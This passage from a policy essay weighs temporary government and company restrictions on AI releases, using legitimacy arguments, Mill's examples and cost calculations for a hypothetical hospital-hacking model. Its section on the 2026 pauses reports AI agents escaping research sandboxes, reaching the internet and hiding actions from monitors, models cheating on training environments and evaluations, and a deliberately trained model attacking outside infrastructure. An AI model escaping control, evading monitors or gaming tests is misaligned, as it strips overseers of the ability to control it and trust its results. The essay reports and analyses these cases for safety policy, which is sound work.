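4. The case for the restriction depends on an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.
5. Reasonable people can reject any such estimate, because no past cases, reliable theory or relevant track record supports it.
6. Therefore the government should not impose the restriction.

They think a policy most needs justification when its burdens are heavy and fall unevenly, as they would on people who rely on open models. They don't object to companies using such forecasts privately. On this view, OpenAI could cancel one of its own models on a hunch, but a government couldn't ban it for the same reason.

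Tokson objects that the second premise, if taken seriously, would invalidate a massive share of existing law and prevent most new regulation. The dispute over leaded petrol supports him. Four of the nine judges in *Ethyl* rejected EPA's case, and they were presumably reasonable people. If their disagreement had been enough to make the rules illegitimate, refiners could have kept adding as much lead as before.

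A defender could adopt a narrower version of the premise. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argues that citizens should settle fundamental political questions with reasons that others can accept, including uncontroversial scientific conclusions. A forecast of extinction would probably fail that test. But Rawls applies the test mainly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and a six-month delay to one product hardly involves either.

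Narayanan and Kapoor also relax the requirement for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption. Under their principle, then, a more burdensome restriction needs a justification that more people can accept. This version mostly withstands Tokson's objection, but a duty to report incidents could meet the relaxed requirement, and a short delay might too.

The fourth premise is false for many restrictions. The hospital regulator relies on a test in which the model broke into a copy of a hospital network, and on a count of hospitals without offline records, rather than on a forecast of extinction. Reasonable people can't easily reject either piece of evidence. They can reject her judgement that protecting patients is worth $2 billion, but legislatures routinely settle such disagreements by voting.

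The second premise also applies only to limits that governments impose. If the regulator allows the release, patients face a danger because the developer believes that its filters will work, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. Under Scanlon's test, the patients' objection would be considered alongside the developer's. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that government coercion needs a special justification, since only governments can lawfully fine or imprison people. That reply has some force, but the government also forbids patients from breaking into the developer's offices to switch the model off, so it has some responsibility for protecting them.

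People who support restrictions can accept part of the legitimacy argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thinks some government action is necessary but acknowledges that it may coerce people who doubt the risks, and that they may be right. He concludes that rules should be as simple as possible and impose the least burden necessary.

### Mill's bridge and Mill's poisons

John Stuart Mill reached a similar view in *On Liberty* (1859). He accepted that governments may prevent crimes and accidents as well as punish people afterwards. But he thought they were much more likely to abuse the power to prevent than the power to punish, because almost any legitimate freedom could make some crime easier.

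Mill imagines an official who sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if there is "not a certainty, but only a danger", Mill says the official should warn him and let him choose. He makes an exception for children and people who can't think clearly at the time.

This standard for forecasts is demanding, but it applies to a risk that a person takes with his own life. It suits an adult who uses a companion chatbot, for whom a clear warning may be enough. Mill's exception leaves room to do more for a child. The bridge is a poor comparison for the hospital patients, because they aren't choosing to take the risk.

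Mill's discussion of poisons fits them better, since a buyer may want to kill somebody else. If people used poisons only for murder, he would ban them. Because they also have legitimate uses, he prefers labels and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He opposes requiring a medical certificate for every purchase, because that would always make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes make them impossible.

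A developer could likewise let identified security workers use a model's hacking abilities and record what they do with them. OpenAI has a similar plan to limit Astra's advanced hacking work at first to a small group of testers. Such a register hardly hinders honest users, but it deters only people who fear being caught. It does little to stop criminals abroad and nothing to stop people who run an open-weight model in private.

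### The marks of extraordinary intervention

In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe what makes a government's response to a technology extraordinary. Such a response tends to restrict people before harm has occurred, burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. It needn't do all of these things, but the more of them it does, the stronger its justification must be.

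These marks separate cases that people often discuss together. Delaying the hospital model has the first two, because the developer would bear the burden of what criminals might do. A limit on companion chatbots has less of the second, since the company's own product is talking to the child. California's SB 53 lacks the third because it went through the legislature. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves put voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale and call US chip export controls modest.

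They warn that stronger measures would have to keep expanding. Nuclear controls have been costly, but they partly work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to restrict open-weight models, and then even paid access to capable ones.

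Their historical examples show governments overreacting. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

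Encryption is a good warning that restrictions can block benefits that are hard to foresee, because few people in the early 1990s could have known how much commerce would depend on it. It is weaker evidence that restrictions on AI would also prove mistaken. Encryption mainly hides what criminals say, and a bomb manual leaves all the work to its reader, but a hacking model can carry out part of the crime. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Americans have sometimes accepted greater government powers, as when dynamite bombings led to wider FBI surveillance.

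### Whether resilience protects people in time

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. When worms began spreading through the internet, software makers improved their browsers and operating systems, tested them automatically, released fixes faster and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have also been free for years, and defenders have made better use of them than attackers because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

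The essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises the idea that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the car, but takes seriously the possibility that it will soon build better versions of itself. He writes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he concludes that AI is abnormal and implies that governments may have to stop companies from selling dangerous products, though he doesn't say which restrictions he wants. In April, Thompson (2026) had written that AI companies were becoming more cautious after Anthropic called its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release.

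AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will make today's assumptions about AI's limits irrelevant. If so, earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how much time defenders will have.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that society has sometimes been slow to build resilience. For a while, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage. In the hospital-network case, suppose the repairs start when the developer finishes its model and take five months. Open-weight models with the same hacking ability appear after four months, whether or not the developer has released its own. If the regulator allows the release at once, hospitals are unprotected for five months. If it imposes a six-month delay, they are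 unprotected for only one month, from the arrival of the open models until the repairs are finished.

On these figures, the last two months of the delay protect nobody, because attackers already have the open models. A four-month delay would do as much good and burden restricted users for less time. If hospitals needed two years for the repairs, the same delay would cut the unprotected period only from 24 months to 20. The short lead that Kapoor and Narayanan cite against restrictions is therefore a reason to keep restrictions short, but a short lead can still be valuable when repairs also take months.

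Faster progress in AI would change which kind of resilience is worth investing in. If models with new ways of attacking appeared every three months and each round of repairs took five months, hospitals would always be behind. Offline copies of patient records would still help, because hospitals can make them without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. Thompson's worry is therefore also a reason to invest in such defences before the next model arrives.

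Resilience counts as a less restrictive alternative only if somebody provides it. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that the US government often doesn't because many agencies and legislators have to cooperate and any of several can block the work, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. A regulator who can delay a model but can't fund hospitals has to plan for the defences the hospitals will have. She should still ask why other defences are missing, because if she always orders a delay, the legislature has less reason to pay for them.

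Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but hospitals and taxpayers will probably have to buy the offline copies. The patients would then be paying for protection against a danger they didn't create. A legislature could address that complaint by making developers contribute to the cost while leaving them free to release their models.

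## Temporary restrictions and review

Making the hospitals' offline copies takes time, no matter who pays for them. A regulator may therefore want to delay the model's release, even if she could not justify a permanent ban.

A longer restriction has greater drawbacks, and these may grow faster than its length. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, and generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company may therefore keep its place if it waits six weeks, but will probably lose it if it waits a year. Amodei wants companies to slow down but considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

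A short restriction also gives people time to find out whether a longer one is worth its cost.

### What a month of testing is worth

Suppose the hospital regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can get past a typical hospital's defences. If it can, the chance of an attack is 2%; otherwise it is 1 in 100,000. As before, an attack would cost $500 billion, and a six-month delay would cost $2 billion and halve the chance of an attack.

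If she releases the model now, the expected loss is $10 billion if the chance is 2%, and only $5 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Weighting these by 30% and 70% gives about $3.0 billion. A six-month delay halves that loss to $1.5 billion but costs $2 billion itself, for a total of $3.5 billion. If these were her only options, she should release the model now.

Her third option is to hold the model for one month while testers try it on copies of typical hospital networks. She extends the hold to six months if they find that the chance is 2%, and releases the model otherwise. The month costs a sixth of $2 billion, or about $0.33 billion. The month alone doesn't make an attack less likely, because hospitals need five months to make their repairs.

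| Option (costs in billions of dollars) | Chance of attack is 2% | Chance is 1 in 100,000 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 0.005 | 3.0 |
| Delay six months | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 0.0025 ≈ 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Hold one month, then decide | 7 | 0.33 + 0.005 ≈ 0.34 | 2.3 |

The one-month hold costs about $0.7 billion less than releasing the model now, because she pays for the long delay only when it is worthwhile. If the same test took four months, the plan would cost slightly more than an immediate release.

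The answer also has to be able to change her decision. After the first month, the remaining five months would cost $1.67 billion, which is justified only if the chance of attack is at least 0.67%. If the pessimists' figure were 0.5% instead of 2%, she would release the model whatever the testers found, and the first month would be wasted.

### When the test is poor

The $2.3 billion figure assumes the test is perfect. A real test can miss a dangerous model, in which case the regulator pays for the month and still faces the full $10 billion expected loss. It can also flag a harmless model, which she then delays for six months at a cost of $2 billion.

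If the test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model can get past the defences, and she follows its result, her average cost rises to about $2.8 billion. At 70% it is almost exactly the $3.0 billion cost of releasing the model immediately, and at 60% it is $3.2 billion. Testing first lowers her average cost only if the test is right more than about 69% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers may fail to notice dangerous abilities before release. A test that misses some dangerous models can still be worth the month's delay if the alternative is to release the model untested. In this example, a test that never raised a false alarm would be worth the delay unless it missed about two-thirds or more of dangerous models.

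Even a perfect test would leave the 2% figure partly a guess, because it can't show how many criminals will try to use the model.

### Steps that nobody can take back

The example also assumes that she can't reverse a release. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, she could allow the release immediately, test the model during its first month and order its withdrawal if it proves dangerous. Suppose a tenth of a dangerous model's expected loss comes from that first month, and withdrawing the model for the next five months halves the rest. A dangerous model then costs $1 billion in the first month, $1.67 billion for the withdrawal and $4.5 billion for the remaining danger, a total of $7.17 billion. A safe model costs almost nothing, so the average is about $2.2 billion. This is slightly less than the cost of testing first, because patients don't have to wait a month for a safe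 model.

This option is no longer available once the developer publishes the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove and that people can use it unmonitored. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models.

In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model indefinitely, after an earlier delay of a month. He wanted more safety tests and didn't know how long they would take, according to *Techcrunch*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr. OpenAI published the weights that August.

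A restriction can do irreversible harm too, since lifting it won't help a patient who died because doctors missed her cancer in the meantime.

### What makes a restriction temporary

People can rely on a temporary restriction ending only if it has an end date and a specific question that somebody will answer by then. "Can the model get past the defences of at least half of these 20 hospital networks?" is suitable because everyone can recognise the answer, whereas "Is the model safe?" is too vague. To answer the first question, testers need the model, copies of the networks and enough skill to attack them. Preferably, they have no stake in the release.

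Finally, a temporary restriction needs a rule for what happens if no answer comes. If the restriction then lapses, the burden of proof is on the regulator, and if it continues, the burden is on the developer.

In the example, inconclusive tests leave the average chance of an attack at 0.6%. That is just below the 0.67% at which extending the restriction for the other five months would break even, so under the forecast standard she should let it lapse. Under the protection standard, she might extend it because hospitals still couldn't treat emergency patients during an attack. But the reason for the one-month hold was the test, so she would then have to justify a six-month delay by the danger to those patients.

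Without such a rule, she could end up with the six-month delay she originally rejected, even though nobody has learned anything. Suppose she grants the testers a second month and they still find nothing. The remaining four months now cost $1.33 billion and break even at a 0.53% chance of attack. Since 0.6% is above that, finishing the delay looks worthwhile. Each month that passes makes the rest of the delay cheaper, but the protection still comes only when hospitals finish their repairs.

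Incentives can also keep a restriction in place after the reason for it has gone. An official who lifts one may take the blame for the next attack, but few people will blame her for cancers that doctors missed while it was in force. Established companies may also benefit from a slowdown that keeps newcomers out. Huijts warns that agreements between AI companies on the pace of development could break EU competition law if they restrict innovation or disadvantage new competitors, though he distinguishes these from genuine cooperation on safety. A joint pause would presumably be easier to defend as safety cooperation if it had an end date and the companies published the question it was meant to answer.

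An end date can also come too soon. If hospitals need five months and a legislature allows three, the restriction may end just before it would have protected anyone. The regulator should be able to seek an extension if she gives a reason.

### The evidence dilemma

Temporary restrictions are one response to the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting before anyone knows what works and waiting while people are exposed to possible harm. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. An early restriction can work as intended and still turn out to have been unnecessary. In the hospital example, this would happen 70% of the time if the regulator ordered the full six-month delay without testing.

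A temporary restriction reduces the burden of acting early, but it resolves the dilemma only if the evidence arrives before the restriction ends. Testers may be able to find out in a month whether a model can get past hospital defences, but they can't find out in that time whether AI will cause human extinction. A pause meant to prevent extinction would have to help in another way, such as by giving developers time to improve their safeguards.

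Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks. He proposes that companies adopt rough safety measures early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. For example, a company might set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability before anyone can fully justify it, then change it as tests improve. He suggests that critics focus less on the measures' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies list and eventually resolve the open questions.

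A company can use revisions to drop a promise it no longer wants to keep, so frequent revision is a poor safeguard if outsiders have to search for what changed. Anthropic's policy on its next safety level, ASL-4, shows how hard it can be to tell a dropped promise from an ordinary update. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports Anthropic's response that its 2025 policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. But the policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the company had promised in 2023. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but not in the main list of revisions.

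### The pauses of 2026

AI companies imposed several temporary restrictions on themselves in 2026, most of them after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In each case the company set the condition for ending the restriction and decided whether it had met that condition.

| Restriction | End date announced in advance | Condition for ending it | Outcome by December 2026 |
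|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | None | More secure research systems and wider monitoring | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | None | More evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, from September | None reported | Better defences against escape | Resumed on 1 October |
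| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | None | Stricter testing practices | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | None | Working monitors, plus human review in some cases | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: first training stage of its next model | January at the earliest | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress | Still delayed |

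OpenAI's largest training run had the vaguest condition for resuming. When OpenAI announced the hold in August, it didn't say how much evidence of alignment would be enough, or what it would do if the results were inconclusive. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI then said it had added new safety and security requirements for the training environment, which isn't quite the condition it had announced. In the same post, it published encouraging alignment results for its Astra model, but didn't say that those results met the condition. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it was met.

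The August "pause" was also limited, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not halt all research. Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume, which was a sensible way to avoid restricting safe work for longer than necessary.

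The September pause addressed a clearer question: whether AI agents could escape from OpenAI's research systems. To find out, the company told teams of agents to try. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that agents used previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes to break out, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems before resuming training. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though this doesn't rule out a more difficult one.

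This pause evidently helped, because the test exposed real weaknesses and OpenAI repaired them. But OpenAI ran the test and judged the results itself. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before this disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had described further weaknesses from a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

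Anthropic tied its summer restrictions to more specific fixes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says outside hacking tests resumed under new practices. Testers should cut the test system off from the internet by default and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. They should also confirm that the task is possible, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it.

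Anthropic lifted the restriction on training in stages, as it dealt with each reason for it. It built a monitor to detect escape attempts, then let most of the work resume. Some higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn) stayed on hold until a person could review them, and others until the monitor was improved.

An earlier freeze shows that a clear condition can fail in practice. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while staff looked for tasks that models could cheat on or couldn't complete honestly. They flagged more than 10% of the environments, and each had to be fixed before it could be used again. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for too long.

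Anthropic also tested whether such flaws affect a model's behaviour by deliberately training one on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test system and attacked other companies' infrastructure. The same model without this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This supports using a pause to repair training environments, although Anthropic doesn't believe cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

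WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's later delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied by January. Mathur reports that, among other steps, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect model weights from theft. Protecting the weights before training starts makes sense, because a company can't recall stolen weights any more than it can recall published ones. But Anthropic hasn't said how secure the new systems must be before training can begin.

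Anthropic's hold on the general release of some newer models also lacks a measurable condition. Tech Trenches describes the hold as lasting until the filters against misuse improve. The training delay is still in force in December 2026, so nobody knows yet whether Anthropic will extend it.

A delay of fixed length can also postpone more progress as AI development speeds up. METR estimates, according to WSOC-TV, that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay now postpones about as much progress on those tasks as a 12-week delay would have then. A review every six months would also have to cover about twice as much change, which is a reason to schedule reviews for new models as well as on set dates.
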